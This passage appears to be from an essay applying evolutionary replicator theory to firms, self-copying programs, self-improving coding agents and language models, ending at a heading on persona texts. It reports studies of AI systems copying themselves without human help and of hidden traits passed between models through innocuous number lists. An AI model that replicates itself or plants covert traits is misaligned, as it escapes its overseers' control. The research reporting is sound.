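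The first sum is selection between firms. A gained a tenth of the market and B lost a tenth, so this sum is 0.1 × 10 − 0.1 × 6, or 0.4. The second is change within firms, weighted by their new market shares, which is 0.6 × (−0.5) + 0.4 × 1, or 0.1. Selection therefore accounts for 0.4 of the 0.5 rise, although A became less productive as it grew.

In Price's own form of the equation, the selection term is the covariance between productivity and growth, divided by average growth. A's share was multiplied by 1.2 and B's by 0.8, which gives the same 0.4. The term measures only a correlation, so if B lost customers because its shop flooded, the equation would still attribute the 0.4 to selection, though Hull would call it drift.

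The Price equation doesn't require replicators either. Hodgson and Knudsen note that Price's definition of selection covers both choosing some apples from a fruit stall and leaving offspring. Firm A could gain its extra share by opening a branch with the same routines or by serving more people at its existing counter. Only opening the branch copies routines to another group.

The split also depends on the choice of weights. If we weight the changes within firms by their *old* shares and measure selection with the new productivities, each contributes 0.25. Some economists use the old values in both sums and report the remainder separately. In this example they would get 0.4 for selection, 0.25 for change within firms and −0.15 for the combination of the two, which is negative because the shrinking firm improved while the growing one got worse.

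### What productivity studies find

Firms in the same line of business differ a great deal, so selection has plenty of variation to act on. Chad Syverson (2011) reports in *What Determines Productivity?* that in a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant near the top of the range makes about twice as much from the same inputs as one near the bottom.

In *Aggregate Productivity Growth*, Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan (2001) broke down the sources of productivity growth in American manufacturing between 1977 and 1987. Improvement within plants accounted for about half of the growth by one method and about two-thirds by another. New plants replacing closing ones accounted for about a quarter by either method, and shifts of business among surviving plants made up the rest.

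In retail, by contrast, the same economists found that nearly all the growth in output per worker came from productive new shops replacing much less productive ones that closed (*Market Selection, Reallocation, and Restructuring in the U.S. Retail Trade Sector in the 1990s*, 2006). Much of this happened within firms, as chains opened some shops and closed others.

The retail result fits the idea of copied routines well, since a new branch of a chain can start with tested routines. Closing a bad branch and opening a good one is selection if we treat each shop as an interactor, but a change within a single interactor if we treat the whole chain as one. We can't tell from the figures which routines, if any, were responsible for the result.

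### Deliberate choice

The economist Edith Penrose objected to biological explanations of firms in *Biological Analogies in the Theory of the Firm* (1952). She argued that although nobody supposes an organism decides how it will grow, people do decide how a firm will grow, and an explanation by natural selection leaves out their reasons.

Hodgson and Knudsen (2006) reply in *Why we need a generalized Darwinism* that Darwinian principles apply even when people act intentionally. A manager's plan adds a new variant to the population, and we still have to explain why some plans spread and others don't. They also regard a breeder's choice of which animals to mate as a special case of selection, and a manager who decides which routines to copy makes a similar choice.

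Deliberate choices can also be less informed than they look. Franchise owners who added products had reasons to, but their outlets failed more often. Managers at the banks in Zollo's research could have treated each acquisition differently, but they tended to repeat what they had done before.

Penrose's objection still has some force. If managers can find and correct bad routines before their firms lose business, competition between firms will explain less of what happens. The large share of growth that comes from within manufacturing plants is consistent with this. Managers may also be selecting among routines within plants, but that selection depends on what they believe about the routines, which customers may have had no chance to compare.

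### Routines that vary each time

Martha Feldman and Brian Pentland raised a different problem in *Reconceptualizing Organizational Routines as a Source of Flexibility and Change* (2003). People never perform a routine exactly the same way twice. Staff hiring a new colleague may follow the usual steps, but they adjust them to the applicants, the deadline and one another. Feldman and Pentland distinguish the general idea of a routine from its particular performances and argue that each affects the other. If so, it is hard to identify anything in a routine that stays the same long enough to count as a replicator.

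Hodgson and Knudsen's distinction between read errors and copy errors is one answer. Performances can be irregular while the disposition behind them is intact, just as a moth's wings may vary with the temperature while its alleles stay the same. They conclude that researchers should stop identifying routines by behaviour alone and should vary experimental conditions to find the disposition behind the behaviour.

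This answers the observation that performances differ, but it doesn't fully answer the claim that performances change the routine. In an earlier study of a university's student housing, Feldman found that when something went wrong as students moved into their rooms, staff changed the procedure for the following year. Whether an organisation's routines are stable enough for selection to work on has to be judged case by case. A franchise with a fixed template and regular training is a much better candidate than an office that rewrites its procedures every year.

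### Firms without offspring

Firms seldom reproduce the way moths do. A company may last a century and leave no descendant, so there can seem to be nothing for selection to favour.

Hull's account doesn't require interactors to have offspring. The caterpillar that dies in a treetop leaves none, but it spreads the virus. A bank can likewise spread its routines by opening branches, converting the banks it buys, or losing employees to its competitors. Even a firm that is about to fail may have already spread its routines to others that imitated it.

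A firm's line of descent is harder to follow than an organism's because its routines can come from many sources. A moth gets its alleles from two parents, whereas a new bank branch may get its layout from head office, its loan procedures from a consultant and its way of handling complaints from a manager who used to work elsewhere. We can trace each routine separately, but firms may not form a family tree.

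### Passing on what was learned

Firms pass on what they learn, unlike moths, which don't pass on what happens to their wings. If the staff of one branch find a faster way to process loans, head office can teach it to every other branch. Biologists call the inheritance of characteristics acquired during a parent's life "Lamarckian", after the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck. Nelson and Winter described their theory as "unabashedly Lamarckian".

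Hodgson and Knudsen accept that a clerk who imitates another's improvisation may acquire a habit that the other never had, because people copy behaviour and can't directly copy the disposition behind it. But they argue that too much of this would ruin selection, since every accident of performance would get into the next copy and good routines would soon be lost. Firms that use training and incentives to keep their routines stable may therefore have an advantage.

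Some of what looks Lamarckian is more like an ordinary mutation. If a branch changes its loan routine and head office then copies the new routine, the copy reproduces a change in the replicator itself, as happens when mutated DNA is copied. But the branch changed its routine because loans were taking too long, whereas a mutation for darker wings doesn't arise because a moth needs them.

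## Self-copying programs: code as the replicator

A computer can copy a program perfectly, but programs can't evolve by selection unless the copies differ, so researchers have to add a source of variation. Early researchers had the computer make random errors. More recently, researchers have used language models, which are programs trained to produce text and code, to make deliberate changes.

### Tierra and its parasites

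*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray 1991) describes Tierra, a simulated computer with memory for 60,000 instructions. Thomas Ray, a biologist at the University of Delaware, put one self-copying program into it. This "ancestor" was 80 instructions long, with a short pattern marking each end. When it ran, it searched for both patterns, calculated its own length and requested a block of memory of that size. A copying routine then filled the block one instruction at a time, after which the copy got its own simulated processor and started to run.

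Tierra supplies the processors and gives each program a slice of time in turn. A program can write only in its own block and the block it has requested for its next copy, but it can read and run other programs' code. When memory is about 80 percent full, a routine called the reaper starts deleting programs, mostly old ones and those that cause errors. Tierra also introduces random errors, including one for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. At that rate, 92 to 97 percent of copies of the ancestor contain no copying errors. Eigen's formula, applied to these errors alone, implies that the ancestor's sequence can persist with an advantage of less than 10 percent over its mutants.

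In one case, a single error changed the pattern that marks the start of the copying routine into the pattern that marks the end of the program. The mutant therefore measured its length as 45 and copied only its first 45 instructions. Its offspring, which Ray called parasites, had no copying routine and couldn't reproduce alone. But they could copy themselves by running the routine of an intact program that lay within a few hundred instructions of them.

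Like Spiegelman's RNA, the parasites needed no copying machinery of their own because something else supplied it. Short programs had an advantage in Tierra if every program got the same slice of time, but Ray could cancel it by making the slice proportional to length. The smallest program to evolve had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor, according to the University of Delaware's Messenger (1992).

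Some 79-instruction programs evolved resistance to parasites. When Ray placed a 45-instruction parasite between two of them, the parasite reproduced a little and then died out, whereas parasites and ancestors could coexist indefinitely. A 51-instruction descendant of the parasite later overcame the resistance.

Other programs became "hyper-parasites", which drove the parasites extinct. When a parasite runs a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine replaces the location and length stored in the parasite's processor with those of the hyper-parasite. From then on, the parasite's processor copies the hyper-parasite.

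In Tierra, the replicator is the sequence of instructions, and the interactor is the running program, with its processor and block of memory. Ray compared his programs to the RNA world because in both, the same sequence carries the inherited information and carries out the activity. The hyper-parasite's effect on another program's processor is a good example of an extended phenotype, like the virus gene's effect on where a caterpillar dies.

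### Replicators from random code

Ray wrote the ancestor by hand. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) tested whether self-copying programs would appear without a hand-written ancestor. They started with 131,072 random strings of 64 bytes. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values were instructions in their programming language. In each round, the computer paired the strings at random, joined each pair, ran the result as one program and then separated the halves. Programs could overwrite themselves and each other, and the computer did not score them.

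Self-copying programs took over within about 16,000 rounds in 40 percent of 1,000 runs. The researchers concluded that most of these replicators arose because programs modified themselves and each other, not because of lucky starting strings or random mutations. Takeovers were about as common with mutation switched off. In runs that lasted 128 rounds, takeovers occurred in only 3 of 1,000, compared with 22 percent when the researchers had planted a working replicator.

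A later study from the same Google team weakens this conclusion. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) developed a test that detects a self-copying program before it has spread. They then counted how many programs they had to test, on average, to find the first one.

| Source of the programs | Programs tested |
|---|---|
| Programs running on one another | 5 million |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29 million |
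| Random bytes, about half of them instructions | 450,000 |

Random sampling finds replicators faster than interaction does if enough of the bytes are instructions. The researchers chose that proportion, so the comparison isn't quite fair, but it shows that interaction is not an especially good way to find replicators. Interaction is still necessary for spreading them, since a program that never interacts with another has nothing to copy itself onto.

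Whether replicators arise also depends on the programming language. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues found that none arose in SUBLEQ, a language with only one kind of instruction, even after billions of executions. The shortest SUBLEQ replicator they could write by hand took 60 bytes, and a replicator that long is very unlikely to appear in a random string.

In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) added a task by assigning each program a mathematical formula to calculate. They used random 32-byte programs for the Z80, a real microprocessor. In the basic set-up, a program that got the right answers was always chosen to interact with another, while one that failed had a 30 percent chance of being chosen. To be copied, a successful program still needed copying code of its own.

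The first replicators to spread used all 32 bytes for copying, and the number of tasks solved fell as they took over. Later replicators used a Z80 instruction that copies a whole block of memory. This left room for arithmetic, and more programs then solved their tasks. The researchers chose the tasks, but the copying code evolved from random bytes.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Evolution by random errors is slow when a program is long, because most changes break it. The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a language model to modify coding agents, which are systems that write and edit software. Each agent consists of a language model and the ordinary code around it, including its prompts, tools and procedure for tackling a problem. Only this code evolves, while the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behavior, stay fixed.

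The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead. It repeats four steps:

1. It keeps an archive of agents, which at first contains only one simple agent that can run commands and edit files.
2. It chooses a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. Every agent has some chance.
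3. The parent examines records of its own test attempts, proposes an improvement and edits a copy of its code to add it.
4. The new agent attempts 10 benchmark tasks, then 50 more if it does well enough. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

In a simplified version of the second step, an agent's chance of becoming the next parent might be proportional to its score divided by one more than its number of offspring. An agent that solves half of its tasks but has four offspring would get 0.5/5, or 0.1. One that solves a fifth and has no offspring would get 0.2, making it twice as likely to be chosen. The designers added this rule so that the search would explore more kinds of agent, whereas moths don't become less likely to breed because they have bred before.

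After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of problems from real software projects, had risen from 20.0 to 50.0 percent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The improvements included more precise editing tools and a procedure that made several attempts and picked the best. They also carried over between tests, since the agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot. The archive helped too, because the best SWE-bench agent had two ancestors that scored lower than their own parents, and a method that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

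Here the replicator is the code around the language model, and the interactor is the whole running agent, including the model. Variation comes from edits made in response to a problem, like a bank branch's changes to its loan routine.

The code can also work with a different model. When Zhang and colleagues ran the code that did best on SWE-bench with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model than the one used during the run, it scored 59.5 percent, compared with 19.0 percent for the original code. Much of the improvement therefore transfers with the code, without any change in weights.

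### Successors in 2026

Later systems have produced larger gains. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, raised a fixed model's Polyglot score from 50.8 to 93.3 percent by changing only the code around it. They call the code the genotype and the test results the phenotype. Their system can also improve an agent by showing it how an agent from another lineage handled the same task. They call this hybridisation, but the agent receives none of the other's code. It writes its own version of what it has seen, so the process is more like a firm imitating a competitor than like sexual reproduction.

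In the original machine, people wrote the procedure that turns test results into instructions for the next change. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lets agents rewrite that procedure too. Its main experiments kept the weights, the tests and the method for choosing parents fixed. A few other systems, such as *SIA* (2026) and *Evo²* (2026), change the weights as well as the code.

Part of the test can also evolve. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) evolved automated code reviewers alongside the coding agents that the reviewers judged. The best agent solved 82.1 percent of tasks it had not seen during the search, compared with 75.0 percent for a version with a fixed evaluator. But people still chose the standard for the reviewers, because a new reviewer could replace an old one only if it did better on a fixed set of reference judgements,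 such as whether people had accepted a piece of code.

*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that evolves coding agents without using test scores. The system makes several modified versions of one parent agent. A language model then reads them, decides which changes would work well together and writes a new agent that combines those changes. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, this raised the score from 60.0 to 85.6 percent, close to the Darwin Gödel Machine's 86.7 percent.

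This last system is hard to describe as selection in Hull's sense, because an agent's success at tasks doesn't affect what gets copied. The language model judges changes by reading them, as a manager might choose between two routines before customers have tried either. The agents must still pass basic checks that they run properly, and performance collapsed when the researchers removed these checks.

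### Who copies and who sets fitness

Tierra and the Darwin Gödel Machine both have variation, inheritance and differences in success, but they differ in where these come from.

| | Tierra | Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|
| What does the copying | The program's own instructions, or a neighbour's | The surrounding system, with edits by the parent agent |
| What varies | Instructions, through random errors | Code around a fixed model, through deliberate edits |
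| What determines success | Competition for memory and processor time | Mainly scores on a benchmark that people chose |

Ray influenced the competition in Tierra by setting the rules for processor time and deletion, but he didn't specify what a successful program should do. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, emphasises that people did specify this for the Darwin Gödel Machine by picking the benchmarks. The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels nevertheless think such systems are moving closer to evolution without human control.

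### Whether a program that needs help is a replicator

Needing help to be copied doesn't disqualify agent code as a replicator, because all replicators need it. Genes and viruses depend on outside machinery, and even Ray's ancestor program needs Tierra to run its instructions and allocate memory.

A more useful requirement is that changes pass to the copies. *A New Replicator* (Zachar and Szathmáry, 2010) counts anything that helps to produce more of itself as a replicator, but reserves "informational replicator" for things that can also pass on changes. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues found a one-byte program that copies itself in a version of the language Forth. It meets the broad definition but can pass on almost no changes, because changing the byte usually stops the copying. Agent code meets the stricter definition, because an agent can pass an improved editing tool to its descendants.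 The code is also an active replicator in Dawkins's sense, because it affects the agent's score and therefore its chances of being copied.

Ray had a different objection to programs that are "simply copied by the simulator". He argued that their designer must also decide in advance how selection works, so they can't discover ways of succeeding that nobody thought of. This is a fair criticism of the original Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agents can't change the archive or the way it chooses parents. But outside copying doesn't always have this effect. Tierra's 45-instruction parasites needed a neighbour's routine to copy themselves, and they spread even though nobody had designed the system to favour them.

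## Language model weights: copying, fine-tuning and teaching

The Darwin Gödel Machine evolves the code around a language model without changing the model's weights, but weights can be replicators too. Weights are numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Developers keep them in a file, and anyone who has the file and a powerful enough computer can run the model.

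By Dawkins's three criteria, a weight file looks like an ideal replicator. Computers copy it without error, so Eigen's limit on length doesn't apply. Copying takes minutes, whereas training the original may have taken months. A line of copies lasts as long as somebody keeps one. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, counted 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing model weights, between June 2020 and August 2025. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, reported that 11 of the 32 AI systems they tested could make a running copy of themselves unaided.

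A weight file has no effect until a computer loads it. Each running copy, or instance, can then answer questions or write code. If people download a model more often because its instances do these tasks well, the weights are the replicator and the instance is the interactor.

Exact copying gives selection no new variants to act on, because these appear only when something changes the weights. Suppose two models start with 100 copies each, and every month the copies of the better model double while those of the other increase by half. After six months, selection has raised the better model's share from 50 to 85 percent, but neither model has improved.

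*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats training as development, like the growth of a moth, and counts finished models and their lineages as the things that evolve. It seems right not to count every training step as a new generation, even though each step changes the weights, because an ordinary training run adjusts a single set of weights, with no rival copies for selection to act on.

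### Fine-tuning and inherited learning

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, such as legal documents. It is much cheaper than starting again, especially with a method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. If W₀ is one of the model's tables of weights, the new table is

W = W₀ + (α/r) × BA.

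Here B and A are two narrow tables, the rank r is their width, and α sets the size of the correction. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights contains about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, B and A together contain 65,536, or 0.4 percent as many. Developers often share the correction as a separate file, which people can copy on its own, but it works only with the original weights.

A fine-tuned model passes on what it has learned to every copy. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compare this kind of inheritance, which they call Lamarckian, with Darwinian selection among fixed behaviours. In their model, each individual chooses action a with probability f and action b otherwise. In each generation, the environment rewards a with probability p, and everyone who chose the wrong action leaves no offspring. A lineage grows fastest in the long run when f equals p. With any other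 f, it falls behind in each generation by an average of

p × ln(p/f) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − f)),

measured as the logarithm of its growth.

If p is 0.7 and f is 0.5, this comes to about 8.2 percent per generation. If one individual in a million already has the best behaviour, selection alone needs about 170 generations to spread it to half of the population. If every individual halves its distance from the best behaviour by learning and passes on the result, the loss falls to about a quarter of its previous size each generation, regardless of how rare the best behaviour was at first.

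Lo and Zhao's results are about an idealised population, but they suggest why fine-tuning can change models so quickly. Lo and Zhao also show that if individuals judge their improvements by the wrong standard, searching harder only brings them to the wrong behaviour sooner.

The word "Lamarckian" fits fine-tuning a little awkwardly because the learning changes the replicator itself, here the weights. The same was true of a bank branch's new loan routine.

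### Family trees on Hugging Face

Developers who upload a fine-tuned model to Hugging Face can record which model they started from. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses these records to draw family trees from a collection of 1.86 million models. It compares related models by their metadata, such as licence, languages and task.

Models from the same family were much more alike than models picked at random. But two models fine-tuned from the same parent were, on average, more similar to each other than to the parent. Random mutation would produce the opposite pattern. If each child changed a random tenth of its parent's traits, it would share 90 percent of them with the parent but only about 81 percent with a sibling. So the changes in siblings must tend to go in the same direction.

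The child model's licence differed from the parent model's in 15 percent of about 320,000 cases, and 84 percent of those changes fit a single ordering that runs broadly from restrictive to permissive licences. Some of the changes may breach the parent's licence. Fine-tuned models tended to list fewer languages than their parents, usually keeping English, and their documentation was on average about half as long.

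Laufer and colleagues suggest that such trends reflect pressures from the market and developers' habits. That is plausible, but a trend between parents and children isn't evidence of selection. In the Price equation, it belongs to the term for change within lineages. Selection would mean that models with permissive licences left more descendants than those with restrictive ones.

The metadata also reflect inheritance through weights imperfectly, because a developer can change a model's labels, such as its licence, without changing its weights, and vice versa. The study is therefore better evidence of what developers do with models than of what the weights preserve.

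### Merging and compression

Developers can also merge two models. Laufer and colleagues compare merging to sexual reproduction, though they found it considerably rarer than the other ways of deriving a model. The simplest method is to average the two sets of weights, which is closer to blending inheritance. If a weight is 0.2 in one parent and 0.6 in the other, it becomes 0.4 in the merged model. Unlike blending in animals, this need not reduce variation, because people can keep using the parent files.

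Compression produces a variant as a side effect. Its usual form, quantization, rounds each weight so that it takes up less space. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 cuts the file to about a quarter of its size, but leaves only 16 levels for each weight. Nearly every weight changes slightly, yet the compressed model may answer most questions as the original does. Whether it counts as a copy therefore depends on whether we compare the weights or the behaviour.

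Models compressed by quantization spread widely, but few new models are derived from them. Longpre and colleagues found that the use of quantization had grown fivefold, and that developers who compress, fine-tune or repackage other people's models had become a new layer between the original makers and the users. But Laufer and colleagues found that quantized models were far less likely than fine-tuned ones to have descendants. One IBM model, for example, had 13 quantized children and 5 fine-tuned ones. Only two of these had children of their own, and both were fine-tuned.

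### Five ways for a model to reproduce

On Hugging Face, people make the copies and the changes. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, asked whether language models could reproduce and evolve through their own output. He compared five modes:

| Mode | What offspring inherit | Source of variation | Cost of a copy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the weight file | The weights, exactly | None | Copying a file | Replicates but cannot evolve |
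| Retraining from a text | The text | Errors in producing the text | Training a small model | Replicates; selected parts adapt and the rest drift |
| Weights as genome | The weights | Mutations made by a program that the weights produce | Copying a file | Dies out, freezes, or improves a little and stalls |
| Teaching | The text and part of the parent's knowledge | Errors in producing the text | Billions of words or word parts, and days of computing | The text passes on almost exactly, the knowledge only in part |
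| Copying and fine-tuning | The weights and a set of training texts | Changes to the training texts | One fine-tuning run | Not tested |

### A text that trains its own offspring

In the retraining mode, a small model produces a text of 1,791 characters when prompted with "Let there be life!" The text is a program, which Hintze calls a genome. When run, the program builds a new model with random weights and trains that model to produce the same text. Each generation therefore uses the text twice, as instructions for building the offspring and as material for the offspring to memorise. The mathematician John von Neumann had proposed this double use for self-reproducing machines.

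The copies vary because a language model calculates a probability for each possible next character, and software then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Even a model that has memorised a text therefore occasionally produces a wrong character. An offspring couldn't read its parent's weight file, so it could inherit only through the text.

Hintze took 20 offspring texts from one model in each of three generations, and 14, 15 and 14 of them were exact copies. The rest had errors that stopped the program from working. To find out whether harmless errors were inherited, he added a long comment that the computer copies but never runs. A mutation garbled the word "ever" in this comment. All 20 of the mutant's offspring had the same error, and all 20 offspring of one of those offspring had it too.

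The text is the replicator here. The weights are part of the body it builds, because training produces new weights in each generation. The interactor is the trained model together with its program.

The language model Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the first of these texts. Hintze then gave the task to nine leading models, and five of them wrote a text that could be copied for at least two generations. None of the 18 smaller models he ran locally succeeded.

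### Selection for accurate copying

Hintze tested whether selection could improve such a replicator by starting a population of 100 from a deliberately bad one. Only about 5.5 percent of its offspring were exact copies. The replicator's text included 48 lines that worked like genes and added up to settings such as the model's size and its learning rate, which determines how far each training step moves the weights.

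Each model had the same computing budget B. Training it cost C, and each offspring text cost R, so it could produce

(B − C) / R

offspring, rounded down. The ancestor had a budget of 40 trillion calculations, spent 15.6 trillion on training and 1 trillion on each offspring, and so produced 24. The computer then drew 100 offspring at random from the whole pool to form the next generation. It didn't score them, but broken texts could not produce offspring of their own.

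The share of exact copies rose from 5.5 to 92 percent over 16 generations. The population nearly failed early, with only 7 to 12 working models in each of generations 1 to 3. Two mutations account for the improvement, each of which deleted a line break and so disabled two genes. The first made the model slightly larger and the second raised its learning rate, and both changes helped it memorise the text. All 88 working models in the last generation had inherited both mutations.

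In an earlier experiment, Hintze chose parents by how few resources they used to replicate, without checking whether their offspring worked. A mutant that barely trained its model became the parent of nearly the whole next generation, and the population died out because none of those offspring could replicate. Spiegelman's RNA could lose its genes and still be copied because the experimenters supplied the copying enzyme. Hintze's models had to provide part of the copying machinery themselves, so they could not survive by producing many offspring without copying accurately.

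Hintze also followed single lines of descent for longer. One text contained a short story that had no effect on the model. Over 300 steps, selection for efficient and accurate copying reduced the resources needed to make a copy more than 20,000-fold, while the story lost its title and shrank from 2,141 characters to 1,282. Another text included 100 facts, which were also not under selection. After 300 steps, 26 of the lines stating these facts had mutated, and the model correctly answered 84 of 100 questions about them.

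A third text contained 64 letters that controlled a simulated agent, which had to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. Hintze's software selected the offspring with the best controllers, much as a breeder would. The score rose from 47.5 percent to 100 percent in 107 steps. This worked because the training program made the model's predictions uncertain for those 64 letters, so it changed about one in 16 of them while copying the rest of the text accurately. B cells similarly concentrate mutations in their antibody genes.

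### When the weights are the genome

Retraining a model in every generation takes a lot of computation, so Hintze tried using the weights as the genome. The model still produced a text, but the text was now a program that copied the model's weights, changed a few of them at random and saved the result as the offspring. The offspring then produced a text of its own.

Here the weights are the replicator and the text is part of the phenotype, the reverse of their roles in the retraining mode. An error in the text can stop a model from reproducing or change how it makes its offspring, but the offspring don't inherit the error.

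The text also included a controller for the block-catching task. Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. The highest rate changed about one of a model's 10,761 weights per copy. On average, working models improved from 50 percent to between 57 and 60 percent, far short of the perfect controller from the earlier line.

At the highest mutation rate, most of the populations died out. The copying program took up 1,430 of the text's 2,030 characters, so most mutations that altered the text damaged the program. Twelve other populations at this rate stopped mutating. In each, two stray characters had turned the instruction that changed the weights into a comment, which the computer ignored, so every later copy was exact. These models spread because none of their offspring had a harmful new mutation, but they could no longer adapt.

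Hintze tried to prevent this by not letting offspring reproduce if they were identical to their parent. All 80 populations in that test died out.

Copying fidelity conflicts with further adaptation. Selection usually favours fewer errors because most errors do harm, but a computer can reduce them to zero, which no known organism can do. Hintze's result is less general than it may look, because the program mutated everything at one rate and the models were tiny. Varying only the controller had worked well in the retraining mode. On Hugging Face, weights can be copied exactly for years and still give rise to new variants, because people make the changes.

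### Teaching a pre-trained model

The small models had learned little beyond their own text. A real language model has learned far more than it could write into one text, so Hintze tested whether it could teach its offspring instead. He used Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B-Base, which has 0.6 billion weights and was originally trained on about 36 trillion tokens (words or parts of words).

He first fine-tuned the model to produce a replicating text. When run on a computer, this text collected samples of the parent's writing and trained a child, which started from random weights, to match the parent's probabilities for each next token. It also trained the child on the replicating text.

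Hintze measured the child's knowledge by how much of its parent's margin over guessing it recovered:

recovery = (child's score − chance) / (parent's score − chance).

Recovery is the child's score above chance divided by the parent's score above chance. On a test with four choices, chance is 25 percent, so if the parent scored 55 percent and the child 35 percent, recovery would be 10/30, or one third. Hintze found a recovery of about one third across seven tests after training on 2 billion tokens. His best-fitting curve levels off at a recovery of 41 percent, but a straight line fits the data equally well, so it is unclear whether more training would close the gap.

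The child copied the replicating text much more faithfully than it learned its parent's knowledge. With about a billion tokens or more, most of its offspring texts worked and many were exact copies, so the text is a good replicator. One child's text, when run, trained a grandchild. The child inherited only part of its parent's knowledge and was more likely to keep the facts its parent was most confident in. It received none of the parent's weights.

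Making the child model took about two days on a rented graphics processor and cost 100 to 200 dollars. Training a population of 100 child models on 10 billion tokens each would take about four and a half years on one consumer graphics card. Hintze concludes that evolving large models by teaching is infeasible for now.

Copying the weights and then fine-tuning the copy, a mode he did not test, would avoid most of this cost and keep the parent's knowledge. Offspring would need to inherit a set of training texts, with changes that selection could act on. Developers already fine-tune copied weights, but they choose the training data themselves.

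### Traits that pass through numbers

Distillation is training one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. Companies use it to make smaller or cheaper models. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can acquire traits that don't appear in the teacher's output, an effect they called subliminal learning.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment. They told a teacher that it loved a certain animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed any answer that wasn't in the required format and fine-tuned a student on the rest. The student started from the same weights as the teacher, but without the instruction about the animal. Asked for its favourite animal, it often named the teacher's.

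The effect could be very large. In a version of the experiment that used politicians, one model named Donald Trump in about 0.06 percent of answers after training on ordinary number lists, and in about 78 percent after training on lists from a teacher model told to love him. The teachers' numbers were almost indistinguishable from ordinary ones in a statistical test. But the effect was weaker when the teacher wrote chess moves, and some animals became less popular. One of the three models tested showed almost no effect.

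Whether teacher and student begin with the same weights probably matters. Cloud and colleagues proved that when they do, a small enough step towards imitating the teacher on any data cannot move the student further from the teacher on the teacher's own task. Learning to imitate the numbers can therefore make the rest of the student's behaviour more like the teacher's. In the team's experiments, students that began with different weights from the teacher's mostly didn't acquire the trait.

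The effect is also fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. One student model mentioned wolves in 50 percent of its answers when it had the same system prompt as in training and in 13 percent when it had none, compared with 9 percent before training. The effect may matter more in practice than the word "artifact" suggests, since developers often use LoRA to save compute.

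The trait would count as replicated in Hull's sense only if it passed from student to student. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this by fine-tuning a model to prefer owls and then training ten generations of models, each on number lists from the one before. Every generation started as a copy of the model from before fine-tuning, so the preference could be passed on only through the numbers.

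The first model with the owl trait mentioned owls in every answer about animals. The next generation mentioned them in 55.6 percent of answers and the tenth in 21.1 percent, so after the first step the rate fell by an average of about a tenth of its value per generation. The original model, which lacked the trait, never mentioned owls in 300 answers. Without the usual system prompt, the tenth generation didn't mention them either, but its internal activity still differed from the original model's in the same direction as that of the first model with the trait. A trait can therefore be inherited without showing, just as a dark moth might carry the allele for pale wings. These figures come from three lines of descent, two of which Vo and colleagues chose because their teachers' answers usually passed the filter.

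Like birdsong, the trait alternates between two physical forms, here weights and lists of numbers. It is copied successively, as Hull requires, but it lost almost half of its expression in the first step, so it is a poor replicator by Dawkins's standard of fidelity. There was also no selection among the three lines, because each continued regardless of its models' answers about owls.

The filter could produce selection, however. Vo and colleagues trained eight teachers that differed only in their random starting conditions. All of them mentioned owls in every answer about animals, but the share of their number lists that passed the filter ranged from 1.5 to 96.5 percent. One of the teachers with the lowest pass rates wrote mainly words instead of numbers, which left its student little to learn from. In a larger population, the filter would favour teachers that kept owls out of their number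 lists, and each teacher would then be an interactor.

A student model can acquire a teacher's trait without training on anything the teacher wrote. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge model with a hidden trait scores the student's own attempts at a task, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The student acquires the judge's trait, but not if the researchers remove the differences between this judge's scores and an ordinary judge's. The judge acts more like a breeder than a parent, because it gradually shapes the student by favoring some of the student's attempts over others.

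## Prompts and persona texts that users pass on

A language model's behaviour depends on both its weights and the text it receives, so one set of weights can present many personas. Text is also much easier to pass on than weights. Anyone can copy a paragraph from a web page into a chatbot, and the chatbot may reply with a new paragraph for the user to post. If the first paragraph makes such replies and posts more likely, it could spread by selection, with people and models doing the copying. In 2025 some ChatGPT users posted texts that seemed to work this way.

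### Lopez's spiral personas

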